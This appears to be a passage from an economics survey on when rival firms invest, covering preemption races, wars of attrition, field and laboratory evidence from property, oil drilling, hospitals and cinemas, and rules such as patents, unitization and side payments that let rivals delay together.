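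Let p be the probability that the market is good. With the earlier numbers, leading is worth 300p − 100 and following 150p. The two are equal at p = 2/3. In general, if a plant costs I and is worth U₁ to the leader and U₂ to the follower in a good market, the firms start to race when p reaches

I/(U₁ − U₂ + I)

Suppose p is 50% and a report arrives that is right 70% of the time. If the report is favourable, p rises to 70%, leading becomes worth more than following (110 against 105), and the war of attrition turns into a race. If it is unfavourable, p falls to 30% and a leader would expect to lose 10, so both firms hold back until better news arrives.

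A war of attrition occurs only if a firm certain to be the leader would invest before p reaches the racing level. There is then a range of p in which investing is worthwhile but following is better, so the firms wait for each other. If the firm would instead wait for a higher p, the race starts before a war of attrition can.

Frequent and accurate public reports make the race more likely. They give even a designated leader a reason to wait, and the follower learns less from the leader's experience because it would soon have learned much the same from the reports. A large market advantage for the leader also makes the race more likely, because racing then begins at a lower value of p.

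Thijssen and colleagues illustrate the war of attrition with a project that costs 2 and, in a good market, is worth 13.3 to the leader and 13 to the follower. On average, two reports arrive each year, and 70% of them are right. A designated leader would invest once it was 51% sure of a good market, but the firms would not race until they were 87% sure. When favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by one, the firms are 70% sure and each invests with a probability of 45%. When the difference is two, they are 84% sure and the probability is 76%. If the difference reaches three before either has invested, both invest at once without waiting to see the other's result.

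Thijssen and colleagues also simulated whether society, counting both firms and customers, does better with two competitors or a monopolist. They drew 1,000 random markets with poor information and 1,000 with good information. On average, society did better with two competitors when reports were rare and unreliable, and with a monopolist when they were frequent and accurate. Good information makes waiting valuable, but competitors rush to invest anyway. They are also more likely to invest at the same time, in which case both lose their money if the market is bad.

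These simulations include only preemption races, but poor information also tends to produce wars of attrition, in which customers suffer because both firms invest too late. The benefit of having two competitors in a poorly understood market may therefore not hold when the leader's market advantage is small.

### A market that can go either way

Steg and Thijssen model two firms that share a market in which competition has eliminated their profits. Either can pay to move to a new market, which would leave each firm with a monopoly. The monopoly profits available in the two markets fluctuate. When the new market is better, the firms race to switch. When the old one is better but the new one is still worth having, each waits for the other to leave.

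Steg and Thijssen simulated 3,000 possible histories from the same starting point. All of them passed through a war of attrition, but only 20% ended in one. In the other 80%, neither firm had given in by the time the new market became the better one, and the contest ended in a race to move first. Without random shocks, the same contest would always have ended in attrition.

The possibility of a later race also makes a firm in the war of attrition willing to switch at a lower profit than it would accept without the threat of preemption. Otherwise, both markets could deteriorate, the old one faster, and the firms would then race for a new market that was no longer very attractive.

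### Learning from what a rival does

A firm often sees that its rival has invested but not how the investment has turned out. The decision can still be informative if the rival has its own evidence. Suppose a market is equally likely to be good or bad, and two firms each hold a private report on it that is right 70% of the time. A firm with a favourable report is 70% sure that the market is good. If its rival invests, and would have done so only on a favourable report, the firm becomes 84% sure. If the rival has not invested, but would have done so on a favourable report, the firm is back at 50%.

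The firm therefore has a reason to let its rival decide first. But if both wait, neither learns anything, so waiting is worthwhile only if there is a reasonable chance the other will move. Dai and colleagues note that in the models of Chamley and Gale (1994) and Grenadier (1999), firms delay because they expect to learn from one another's decisions. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989) studied the problem for oil companies with neighbouring leases, where one company's well is evidence about the other's land.

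Thijssen and colleagues describe a model by Décamps and Mariotti (2000) in which only bad news can arrive, and a single piece of it proves that the project will fail. The longer the firms hear nothing, the more confident they become. Neither firm is sure what type of rival it faces. Because the firms differ, the model avoids the problem of deciding which of two identical firms should go first.

### Telling a race from a war of attrition

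When two firms both delay investing, an outsider cannot tell from the delay alone whether each hopes or fears that the other will move first. Several signs drawn from the models may help distinguish the two cases.

| Observation | Preemption race | War of attrition |
|---|---|---|
| When the first firm invests | Earlier than a lone owner would | Later than a lone owner would |
| What sets off the first investment | Demand reaching a new high | Often nothing visible |
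| Value of the other firm when the first invests | Unchanged or lower | Higher |
| Effect of giving one owner both opportunities | First investment comes later | First investment comes sooner |
| What a firm wants its rival to believe | That it is about to invest | That it will never go first |

The change of ownership is probably the most useful test, because an outsider can apply it without knowing when a lone owner would have invested. Studies of oil drilling come close to this test by comparing neighbouring leases that share an owner with those that don't. The change in the other firm's value also distinguishes a war of attrition from joint waiting, in which a rival's investment is unwelcome.

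Whether the second firm's decision depends on how the first investment turned out is a better guide to whether firms are in a preemption race or a war of attrition than the time between the two investments. In the standard race, the second firm waits until demand has tripled, but two firms can also invest at the same moment by mistake. In a war of attrition, the second firm may follow at once or, if the first has failed, not invest at all.

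Cheaper copying delays the first investment whether firms are racing or waiting for each other to go, so observing its effect doesn't help to tell the two apart either. A single observation may also mislead if conditions change. In most of Steg and Thijssen's simulated histories, an observer who saw only the final move would have concluded that the firms had been racing, although each had earlier been waiting for the other to go.

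## What markets and laboratories show

Economists rarely know at what level of demand a firm would have invested without rivals, so most who test the models look at how firms respond to volatility instead. A lone firm should wait longer when its market becomes more volatile. A firm that fears preemption should respond less, because a rival may take the opportunity while it waits.

Lambrecht and Perraudin's rule for rivals with secret costs shows roughly how much less. The table uses the earlier project, which costs 100 and breaks even at X = 4, and each hidden rival adds h = 1 to the option root.

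| Volatility | Threshold with no rival | With one | With two | With five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 30% | 11.1 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Tripling volatility nearly doubles the lone firm's threshold, but raises the threshold of a firm with five rivals by only 4%.

Not all models of competition predict that rivals weaken the effect of volatility. In Grenadier's formula for firms that expand in small steps, volatility and the number of firms are separate factors, so tripling volatility nearly doubles the investment threshold whether the industry has one firm or fifty. If rivals do weaken the effect of volatility, that is therefore evidence of preemption and not just of competition in general.

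### Volatility without a race

Oil wells in Texas provide a benchmark, because one company's well hardly affects the price at which another can sell its oil. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Kellogg (2014) estimated the expected volatility of the oil price from the prices of options on oil futures, which cost more when traders expect larger swings. When expected volatility changed, drilling changed by about as much as the theory prescribes. Kellogg also calculated that a company that ignored volatility would have lost an economically significant amount.

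Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, used weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012, when fracking was widespread. They too found that companies drill less when the oil price is harder to predict.

Older evidence is more mixed. Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009) review it in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*. A study of 285 gold mines found that gold price volatility affects owners' decisions to close or reopen a mine. But a study of the North Sea found little connection between volatility and investment. In the international chemical industry, only exchange rate volatility had a clear effect on new capacity, and demand volatility did not.

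### Vancouver's condominiums

Bulan and colleagues studied 1,214 condominium projects built in the city of Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. For each month, they estimated the chance that a developer would start building on a site where construction had not yet begun, given local prices, interest rates and the type and size of the building. They had no construction start dates, so they assumed that work began a year before the government processed the plan dividing the building into separately owned units, a step that happens near completion.

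They used resale prices to forecast volatility each month for seven neighbourhoods. When volatility was one standard deviation higher, the monthly chance of a construction start was 13% lower. A 9% fall in prices would have had the same effect.

That response is smaller than the simplest theory predicts. The average forecast corresponds to volatility of about 20% a year, and a forecast one standard deviation higher corresponds to about 28%. In the running example, that increase would raise a lone owner's threshold from 8 to 10.5, or by about 30%, but the developers behaved as if it had risen by about 10%. Fear of rivals might explain the difference, but so might noise in the price indexes, which accounts for some of the measured volatility. A temporary burst of volatility should also delay a developer less than a permanent increase.

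Bulan and colleagues tested directly for the fear of rivals by counting, for each site, the nearby sites where somebody later built. The average site had 23 such competitors within one kilometre over the following four years, and there the increase in volatility reduced the chance of a start by 13%. With 50% more competitors, the reduction was 9%. For the 5% of projects with the most competitors, volatility had practically no effect. Extrapolating the same estimates to a site with no competitors gives a reduction of about 20%.

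The comparison helps distinguish option value from risk aversion as the reason for delay, which is difficult in most studies of volatility. Many developers are small, own property in only one city and cannot insure themselves against a fall in local prices, so they might delay in volatile times simply because they dislike risk. Bulan and colleagues point out that the erosion of the option to wait would explain why volatility matters less where there are more competitors, but risk aversion would not.

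They interpret the result as support for Grenadier, among others, but it fits the preemption models better, because in Grenadier's formula adding firms would not change the percentage effect of volatility.

The result's statistical significance depends on how one counts competitors. The weakening of volatility's effect is significant at the 1% or 5% level when the count includes all later projects, but only at the 10% level when it includes just those of the next four years, as in the figures above. Counting only projects that were eventually built also assumes that developers could foresee them, and leaves out sites whose owners threatened to build but never did.

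Neighbourhoods with many competitors may also differ in other ways. If hidden demand had attracted developers to certain areas, sites there should have been developed sooner even when prices were calm. Bulan and colleagues found no significant effect, which is a fair argument against hidden demand but a less convincing one against hidden differences between developers. Most projects belonged to shell companies set up for a single building, so the developers behind them cannot be identified from the data. Large developers, who can bear more risk, may have preferred the busiest areas. Some neighbouring sites may even have had the same owner, which would make the count of competitors too high.

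The Vancouver data also bear on Grenadier's explanation of building booms in falling markets. At a given price level, developers were more likely to start building when they could expect prices to rise, but also when they could expect prices to fall. Each percentage point of expected monthly decline raised the chance of a start by about 6%. Bulan and colleagues call this some evidence for Grenadier's panic, in which each owner tries to build before the other can, but the evidence seems weak. Their forecasts of falling prices partly reflect how the index behaves, since an unusually high sale one month produces an apparent drop the next. Start dates are also only approximate, so it is hard to be sure that a developer faced a falling market when work began.

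Schwartz and Torous (2007) reached similar conclusions about office buildings in *Commercial Office Space*. They measured competition with a Herfindahl ratio, the sum of developers' squared shares of local office construction. The ratio is 1 if one developer builds everything and close to 0 if many small developers share the market. Where competition was greater, developers started more buildings, and volatility appeared to delay construction less.

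The ratio is calculated from construction itself, so a boom that draws new developers into a city can lower the ratio and raise building starts at the same time, even if nobody fears preemption. Such a boom could explain the larger number of starts, but it is harder to see how it would explain the weaker effect of volatility, which is the finding that matches the Vancouver evidence.

### Oil companies that wait for each other's wells

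Oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico had a reason to let their neighbours drill first. In *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, Hendricks and Porter (1996) studied 2,255 leases that the US government auctioned between 1954 and 1979 in areas off Texas and Louisiana where no one had yet drilled. A company lost its lease if it did not begin exploring within five years.

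An exploratory well took about three months and cost about $1.5 million in 1972 dollars. Roughly half of the explored tracts were worth producing from. Neighbouring tracts often share the same geology, so a company could learn a good deal about its own tract by watching a neighbour's well. It had little other reason to wait, because inflation-adjusted oil and gas prices barely moved during most of the period.

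Hendricks and Porter treat this as a war of attrition. Suppose two companies own one lease each. Drilling at once is worth $3.65 million on average. A company that sees its neighbour's result first avoids paying for a dry well about half the time, which is worth about $0.75 million. With interest of 1% a quarter, the formula from the previous section gives

λ = 0.01 × 3.65 / 0.75 ≈ 0.05

Each company therefore drills with a probability of about 5% a quarter. There is about a 15% chance that neither has drilled when the last quarter begins, in which case both drill because they have nothing left to wait for. A single owner of both leases would instead drill one well, look at the result, and decide about the other in the next quarter. Lin (2019) observes that when leases have an expiry date, the chance to learn from neighbours leads to too little exploration at the beginning of the lease.

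The records show the rush at the end. The table gives the share of still undrilled leases that companies started drilling each year. The shares are calculated from Hendricks and Porter's counts for the smallest and largest groups of neighbouring leases sold together.

| Year of the lease | Groups of up to 10 leases | Groups of more than 20 leases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 32% |
| 2 | 25% | 23% |
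| 3 | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 35% | 30% |

Differences between leases can explain the decline over the first years, since companies drill their best prospects first. They cannot easily explain the increase in the last year. Within that year the rate peaked in the final quarter.

The order in which companies drilled also suggests that they were learning. At first, the amount a company had bid for a lease was a good predictor of whether it would drill. As the lease aged, the bid became a poorer predictor and drilling nearby became a more important one. Leases drilled in the final year of their term were less likely to produce, and produced less when they did.

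The number of wells drilled nearby predicted companies' decisions better than the number that found oil. This fits badly with the idea that companies should care most about whether their neighbors found oil. Hendricks and Porter suggest that a company can see a rival's rig long before it learns the result. If so, it could infer from the drilling alone that the rival was optimistic.

Companies never drilled 24.3% of the leases, although they had paid an average of almost $3 million for those they left unexplored. Hendricks and Porter note that their model predicts 25%. But this match is little evidence of whether the companies cooperated, because a single owner of two leases would also abandon the second after a dry hole on the first. Separate owners can still explore less than a single owner would. In their model, neither company drills if neither lease looks worth drilling on its own, even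 when the information about the other lease would make the first well worth its cost.

The previous section suggested comparing leases that share an owner with leases that don't. Hendricks and Porter make a similar comparison by measuring how concentrated the ownership of each group of leases was. Where a few companies held most of the leases, they drilled somewhat more in the first year, as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant. The contrast was clearer between groups of different sizes. In about two thirds of the groups with ten leases or fewer, drilling ended before the final year, so the companies may have coordinated when there were only two or three. Agreements to pool an oil field covered only 383 of the 2,255 leases.

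A shortage of rigs could have made the rush at the end larger, since a company with many leases and few rigs would leave its least promising leases until the deadline. But a shortage doesn't easily explain the growing importance of neighbours' wells, which also supports Hendricks and Porter's case.

When two companies draw on the same pool of oil, each wants to reach it first, and this race can also hide a war of attrition. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* (2022) avoids this problem by looking at infill wells, which companies drill after they have secured the mineral rights and finished a first well. An infill well affects the value of a neighbour's land almost entirely through the information it reveals, and going first brings little advantage, so delays in drilling are much easier to attribute to learning.

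### Scanners and drive-in cinemas

Waiting for information is easiest to observe where being first has little value. Being first matters more to hospitals that buy expensive equipment, because the first to offer a new scan or operation may attract patients from neighbouring hospitals.

Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, studied when US hospitals bought magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. Because nobody can observe when a hospital would have bought one if it had not feared its rivals, Schmidt-Dengler modeled the timing game and chose the profits and costs that best reproduced actual adoption dates in markets of different size and structure. Researchers can then use the model to estimate what hospitals would have done under other rules.

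Competition substantially changed the hospitals' adoption dates and joint profits. Most of the change came from business stealing, where a hospital counts the patients it takes from a neighbour as a gain even though the two hospitals together gain nothing. Preemption, the extra hurry to be first, accounted for a small but significant share.

In the running example, early investment and duplicate investment each accounted for half of the loss. For MRI scanners, duplicate investment accounted for a much larger share, so a rule that only stopped hospitals from racing to invest would have left most of the loss in place.

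These conclusions depend on the model being right, because Schmidt-Dengler inferred the profits from the adoption dates rather than measuring them. More recent work supports the view that business stealing matters. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* (2020) models Japan, where medical institutions are free to buy as many MRI scanners as they like. Its simulations suggest that they buy too many, and that restricting or taxing purchases would substantially increase social welfare.

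Horn, Sacarny and Zhou (2021) looked at patient numbers rather than inferring profits from a model. When a hospital bought a surgical robot, more men with prostate cancer came to it for treatment. The increase in the local market was smaller but still significant, so some of the robot's patients came from other hospitals and others would not otherwise have had this kind of surgery. In the models' notation, a rival's purchase lowers y01, the profit of the hospital that has not bought, but the second robot may still add to the industry's revenue.

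Preemption had a larger effect on drive-in cinemas. Gil, Houde and colleagues (2021), in *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, followed the spread of drive-ins in the United States from 1945 to 1957. Their test relies on market size. A small town can support only one drive-in and a large city can support several, whoever opens first. In mid-sized markets, opening early may deter a rival, so firms have a strategic reason to hurry only in those markets.

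Gil and colleagues estimate that the motive to preempt rivals increased early entry by up to 50% in mid-sized markets, without changing how many cinemas operated in the long run. Comparing markets by size helps separate this motive from differences in profitability that researchers can't observe. If unusually attractive towns simply drew more cinemas, early entry should increase steadily with market size, with no obvious reason for extra entry in mid-sized markets.

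The different results for scanners and cinemas need not conflict. A hospital that buys the second scanner can still find enough patients to fill it, while the owner of a second drive-in can expect to earn much less in a town with too little demand for two. The earlier table on what the follower can earn showed that preemption does the most damage in markets like the drive-in's.

### Races in the laboratory

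In an experiment, the researcher sets the costs and volatility, so profitability is not hidden from them. In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) had groups of participants compete for a single investment whose value changed randomly. The first to invest received its value at that moment minus their own cost, and the others received nothing. Participants knew their own cost but not anyone else's.

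This is close to Lambrecht and Perraudin's model, except that the groups had three members. According to the working paper that preceded the article, 72 participants played in 600 such groups, the value tended to rise, and the opportunity could disappear at any moment. A participant who waited could therefore lose it to a rival or to bad luck, whereas a participant investing alone faces only the second risk.

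Competition drastically lowered the value at which participants invested, as the theory predicts. The participant with the lowest cost usually invested first, which also fits the theory, because someone with a lower cost can accept a lower value and has more to lose if a rival invests first.

In the first table of this section, two hidden rivals reduce the threshold from 8 to about 5.3 when volatility is 20%. That removes two thirds of the distance between the lone firm's threshold and break-even, so "drastically" describes roughly what one should expect even if every participant behaves perfectly, and a drop of this size isn't a sign of panic.

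*War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) reports another experiment, in which participants ran firms in an overcrowded market and each wanted the other to leave. Across 3,800 contests, the less efficient firm tended to leave first, and the time it took to leave was surprisingly close to the model's exact predictions. Whether the instructions described the stakes as gains or losses made little difference.

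The experiment makes the oil companies' delays more believable, because it shows that people with modest stakes and some practice come close to the right answer about how long to hold out against a rival. The comparison is imperfect, since firms in the experiment wait for a rival to give up, while an oil company waits for its rival to act and then learns from the result.

Neither experiment gives participants a chance to wait together. In the preemption game, participants earn nothing before they invest and nothing if they lose, and joint waiting cannot survive under those payoffs. To test whether rivals can hold back without a contract, an experimenter would have to give them existing profits that the first investment would reduce. Field data are unlikely to settle the question, because two established firms tacitly holding back look much the same as two firms that have no good project.

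### What the evidence can support

The number of competitors is a poor measure of the threat of preemption, as the models with many firms showed, though it is the most convenient measure of competition. The threat depends more on how much a firm would lose if a rival moved first. Gil and colleagues come closest to measuring this by asking where an early entrant could keep a rival out. The counts used for property may still work reasonably well, because a developer surrounded by building sites probably has more to lose by waiting.

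Investment dates are also weak evidence about profits. Developers who keep delaying in volatile times may, like Leahy's competitive firms, gain very little by it. But if volatility no longer delays a developer at all, rivals have probably removed most of the value of waiting. The Vancouver result is therefore more informative about the most crowded sites than about the average one.

Selective publication could exaggerate all of these effects, since journals are more likely to accept studies that find an effect. This is not a major concern for the basic effect of volatility, because disappointing results were also published and Kellogg's estimate matches the size the theory predicted in advance. The claim that competition weakens the effect has been tested less. Both property studies support it, but some of the Vancouver estimates are only just statistically significant, and a similar study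 that found no effect might never have been published.

None of these firms was doing research, where a rival's progress may be secret and the loser may be left with nothing. A developer knows what a building will cost and how long it will take, and still owns the land after losing a race. An oil company can see its neighbour's rig, and a hospital buys a scanner that someone else has already invented. The small share of preemption among hospitals is therefore no reason to expect a small share in a patent race.

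The payoffs in Anderson and colleagues' experiment are more like those of a patent race, because the winner takes everything. But participants collected the prize as soon as they invested, so their rivals could not respond. A firm that opens a research laboratory gets only a chance of success, and its rivals have time to respond. In Weeds' model, fear of that response can deter a firm from starting the race at all.

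## Contracts and rules that let rivals delay together

Without a contract, rivals can delay together only if their existing profits are the right size, and many have no existing profits. Firms and governments can help rivals delay by deciding who holds the option to invest, narrowing the gap in payoffs between leading and following, or making it easier to catch and punish a firm that moves early.

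The table shows the two firms' joint value under several rules in the race for a plant that costs 100. Each value is calculated at X = 5.33, where the race would begin.

| Rule | First plant at | Second plant at | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 5.33 | 16 | 22.2 |
| Ban on building before X = 8 | 8 | 16, or 8 by mistake | 22.2 |
| First firm pays the second 12.5 | 8 | 16 | 33.3 |
| One firm has the right to go first | 8 | 16 | 33.3 |
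| One owner for both opportunities | 8 | never | 44.4 |

The firms gain nothing from the ban. When it expires, both want to lead, and the risk that they build at the same time cancels the gain from waiting, as in the earlier market that opens at X = 8. An agreement to wait therefore has to specify what happens when the wait ends.

Fishing has a similar problem. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith explain in *Slowing the race to fish* that a cap on an industry's total catch leaves fish for the future, but crews still race to catch them before the season closes, and the cap can even make the race worse. Catch shares divide the cap among individuals, who can then fish when they like. Across 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares, the race slowed on average compared with similar fisheries that did not. The season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for lower-value species caught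 alongside others.

### Giving one firm the option

*Priority option* (Grasselli, Leclère and Ludkovski, 2012) calculates what a firm would pay for the right to go first. In the example, this right is worth 100 × (X/16)² while demand X is below 8, or 11.1 at X = 5.33. If a government auctioned it at that level of demand, each firm would bid up to 11.1, so the government would collect the whole gain from waiting and the firms would end up no better off than in the race. An exclusive right to the entire market would sell for up to 44.4.

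A firm with priority may also wait too long. Grasselli and colleagues' equations imply that the firm waits if the market opens when X is between about 12.9 and 21.8. If it invested near X = 16, its rival would follow almost immediately, so it prefers to wait for demand either to fall, which would give it longer alone in the market, or to rise enough to make sharing attractive. At X = 18, two plants would each be worth 125 more than they cost, yet under the rule neither firm invests.

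Patents can protect the option to wait if the government grants them early. *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (Kitch, 1977) calls an opportunity to develop a known technology a "prospect" and compares patents to mineral claims in the American West. A prospector who found minerals at the surface could claim the exclusive right to dig before anyone knew whether the deposit would pay. Similarly, an inventor can patent a copying process while it still makes only poor copies, then improve it without fear of losing it. Xerography was patentable in 1937 but did not become a commercial product until 1950.

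Kitch argues that the patent's owner can also coordinate later research, so that firms do not repeat each other's work. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, found that patent races are common, especially in information technology, and that winning one leads a firm to do more follow-on innovation. This supports Kitch's theory only weakly, because the losers might have done as much if the patent had not blocked them.

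### How the race can move to the right itself

If a government gives an exclusive right to whoever claims it first, rivals may just race earlier, to claim the right. Kitch describes how patent law forces inventors to file quickly, since a rival may file first and the application need only describe something that works.

Haddock, in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, gives the example of farmers in the east who could move to an empty plot in the west. Their equipment and labour earn 200 a year in the east. They would earn less in the west at first, but the amount grows by 10 every year. The best time to move is when earnings in the west reach 200. If the first occupant gets the land, however, each farmer has a reason to move a little before the others. At a discount rate of 10%, somebody moves ten years too early, and the losses in those ten years cancel all the later gains.

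In the running example, suppose a firm can claim the whole market by spending 10 on preliminary work. The claim is worth 10 when X is only about 2.5, so a firm claims the market then and makes no net gain. It still builds the plant at about the right time, but the race to claim the market has eliminated the value of waiting.

When fishery regulators base rights on past catches, boats may enter just to build up a record. The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Control Date for Qualifying Landings History in the Western Gulf of Alaska* (2013) set a cut-off of 1 March 2013 that regulators could use when deciding whose past catches would count. Its stated purpose was to discourage speculative entry. In an earlier notice about Pacific cod, the agency warned that fishing after 11 December 2005 might not count towards a future right.

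An auction avoids the race by selling the right before anyone has spent money to win it. Yoram Barzel suggested this for inventions in a 1968 footnote, and Abramowicz takes up the idea in *The Uneasy Case for Patent Races over Auctions*. One practical problem is that officials would have to define inventions that do not exist yet. An earlier version of the paper, *Patent Auctions*, points out that a firm which wins by promising a low price or a short patent has less reason to develop the invention. It concludes that the existing patent system is probably better in general, but it also proposes auctions that would only reduce the number of racers. Fewer racers would waste less, but in the running example the combined value of two racers is still only half that of a single owner.

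Oliar and Stern (2019) describe a trade-off in when to award rights. An early award may go to someone who cannot make the best use of the resource, while a late one prolongs a wasteful contest. Golden (2025), in *Patents' "Self-Consistency" Question*, finds that a patent-racing model supports stricter limits on what inventors can patent, so that minor early advances block less later work. But Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, observes that racing also benefits consumers, because a patent claimed earlier expires earlier and the monopoly on the invention ends sooner.

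A deadline on an exclusive right restores some of the pressure to invest early. In *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024) studied shale gas leases in Louisiana that expired unless the company drilled a well. Drilling bunched in the last months before expiry, and some of these wells had negative expected profits. In their model, a deadline by itself reduces total surplus. But companies also had to pay the landowner a royalty, typically 20% to 25% of revenue, which makes them drill too late. With a 25% royalty, adding the deadline slightly raised total surplus in the model, recovering about 7% of what the royalty had destroyed.

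### Paying the firm that goes second

Firms can also delay preemption by agreeing to share the payoff. If whichever firm builds first must immediately pay the other a fixed sum T, leading is worth L − T and following is worth F + T, so the race begins where L − F = 2T. At X = 8, L is 50 and F is 25, so a payment of 12.5 moves the preemption point from 5.33 to 8.

Each firm is worth 37.5 at X = 8, so at X = 5.33 it is worth 16.7 instead of 11.1. The two firms' combined value is still below the maximum of 44.4 because of the cost of the second plant.

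A payment of 5 would delay the first investment only to about 6.2. If the payment is more than about 15.5, each firm would rather receive it than lead when the time comes to build, and the race turns into a war of attrition. (Some models of AI races apply the same idea through liability or shared prizes.)

Licensing can also prevent the second plant. Kitch describes a patent owner that shares its income with a rival so that the rival has no reason to develop a substitute. In the example, the second firm gains 100 by building at X = 16 and the first loses 200. Both would be better off if the first firm paid the second between 100 and 200 never to build.

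Small cross-ownership stakes can make the race worse. Suppose each firm receives a quarter of the other's profit, net of the other's plant cost. The second firm now bears part of the loss its entry causes the first, so it waits until X = 24 instead of 16. Leading becomes more attractive because the leader has the market to itself for longer. The first investment therefore comes earlier than before, at X = 4.8, and each firm's value at X = 4 falls from 6.3 to 5.6. The race ends only when each firm owns half of the other, because then neither cares which one leads. A merger or an equal joint venture has the same effect. The combined firm builds one plant at X = 8, and the partners share the full 44.4.

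### Why oil companies fail to pool their fields

If pooling can end a race, companies should want to pool voluntarily. Oil is a good test because the gains from pooling are large. Under the traditional American rule, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, so companies above the same reservoir drill too many wells and pump too fast. This lowers the pressure in the reservoir and leaves much of the oil trapped underground. Unitization solves this by letting one operator run the whole field and dividing the net revenue among the owners. According to a 1940s trade journal, early unitization could increase the amount of oil recovered two to five times in some types of field.

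Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, found that most private negotiations still failed. The companies had to agree on permanent shares, because once a single operator runs the field, no one can tell which lease the oil came from. Each company knew more about its own lease than the others did, and engineers disagreed even about the same rock. On the Prentice field in Texas, their estimates of how much oil the rock could hold differed by 60% to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

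Owners of small, productive leases had the most reason to hold out. A large company that delayed a deal to get a better share for one lease would damage its other leases, but if a small company delayed, most of the damage would be to its neighbours' leases.

The law made a substantial difference:

| Place | Rule | Share of oil from fully unitized fields, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Companies encouraged to pool before drilling | 82% |
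| Oklahoma | 63% of operators, by acreage, can compel the rest | 38% |
| Texas | Everyone must agree | 20% |

Differences in field size and age explain little of the gap between Wyoming and Texas. After allowing for both, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that federal policy raised the unitized share by 59 percentage points and Oklahoma's policy raised it by 14.

The timing of negotiations seems to matter more than federal involvement. Before drilling, nobody knows which leases are best, so companies can divide the revenue by acreage. On older federal fields, where companies had already drilled, negotiations broke down as they did in Texas.

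Partial agreements can be expensive. The owners of the Slaughter field in Texas could not agree to form a single unit, so they formed 28 smaller ones. To stop oil from moving between units, they spent $156 million drilling 427 wells along the boundaries. In Louisiana's shale fields, state rules now combine the leases in each square mile by default. One company operates the wells, and all parties share the costs and revenue by acreage.

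Companies that resist private agreements also lobby against laws that would force them to join. Libecap and Wiggins use this lobbying to explain why Texas kept its unanimity rule. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States*, add that forced unitization may not improve welfare in some circumstances.

### What makes a promise to wait credible

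Firms that cannot agree on shares might instead promise to wait. If firm A promises not to build before X reaches 8 and firm B believes it, B builds just before X reaches 8. A loses nothing by making the promise here, and B gets the entire gain from waiting. Grasselli and colleagues say that a firm that must go second loses value when demand is low, but their own formula shows no such loss.

A firm's promise to wait can backfire and bring the first investment forward if the firms would otherwise have waited together. In the earlier example where each firm already earns 0.25X, both can hold back until X = 32, because if one built early, the other would catch up at X = 16. Suppose A binds itself not to build before X = 32, whatever B does. B no longer has to fear that A will catch up at X = 16, so it builds at X = 10.7. At X = 4, the promise raises B's value from 26.6 to 32.8 and lowers A's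 from 26.6 to 20.3.

A firm can avoid this problem by promising to wait only as long as its rival waits. The promise is credible without a contract if responding as promised is in the firm's own interest, as catching up at 16 is here. Otherwise, the firms need a penalty to make it credible.

The penalty must at least match what a firm could gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two firms in the new market agree to toss a coin when X reaches 8 and let the winner build first. Each expects 37.5 from the toss but could get almost 50 by building just before it, so a fine of 12.5 is enough to deter a breach. If only half of breaches are punished, the fine must be 25. If the firms toss the coin in advance, the loser expects only 25 from keeping the agreement and could still get almost 50 by building just before X reaches 8, so the fine must be 25 even if every breach is punished. As with oil leases,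 it is easier to hold firms to an agreement before they know who will do best under it.

Penalties also work only if someone notices the breach. Kitch points out that people can see a fishing boat, whereas a firm can investigate a technology in secret and leave no trace. A pact not to build plants is therefore easier to enforce than a pact not to do research.

Firms outside the pact can also undo it. Haddock explains that restraint attracts newcomers because it raises the return from capturing what remains. Suppose A and B agree to wait until X = 8, but an identical third firm, C, has not signed. C builds just before X reaches 8 and gets a position worth about 22, leaving A and B with about 11 each, no more than they would have had in an open three-way race. A pact among rivals needs either to include everyone who could invest or to be backed by a law that keeps the others out.

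### Telling useful delay from a cartel

A cartel would also want a law that keeps others out. The payment of 12.5 could be illegal, as Huisman, Kort and colleagues assumed any deal to compensate the follower would be. Texas antitrust law effectively prohibited even unitization until 1949. AI developers who want to slow down together now face a similar legal question.

Haddock's comparison of two kinds of entry suggests that an agreement between rivals is useful if their extra profit comes from avoiding waste, and harmful if it comes from customers who pay more or wait longer. A firm that joins a race for a fixed prize uses up labour and equipment without adding to the prize. Entry into a monopolised market, by contrast, raises output and lowers the price, so customers gain more than the existing firms lose.

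Most agreements do some of both, so the amounts matter. Suppose that for every 1 the first plant earns, customers gain s beyond what they pay. The plant is then worth 25(1 + s)X to society, and the best time to build it is when X reaches 8/(1 + s). The second plant is built at X = 16 whether the firms race or make the payment, so only the first plant's timing matters. Comparing the first plant's total value, less its cost, at the two dates shows that waiting until X reaches 8 is better than racing at 5.33 only if s is below 0.25. If s is 0.5, racing builds the plant at the best time for society, because 8/(1 + s) is then 5.33.

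For inventions, this test often counts against delay. *Patent Auctions* notes that Barzel's case for later innovation assumed that the inventor receives the full social benefit, whereas research suggests that much of it goes to others. The case for cooperation is stronger in oil fields, because unitization increases the amount of oil recovered and a single field usually has too small a share of the market for its owners to raise the price.

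The arrangement that is best for the firms may be worse for everyone else. A merger saves the cost of the second plant but permanently removes a competitor. If at X = 16 the second plant would have been worth more to customers than the yearly interest on its cost, which is 4, preventing it destroys more value than it saves. A payment that affects only the date of the first investment recovers less of the firms' value but leaves them free to compete afterwards.

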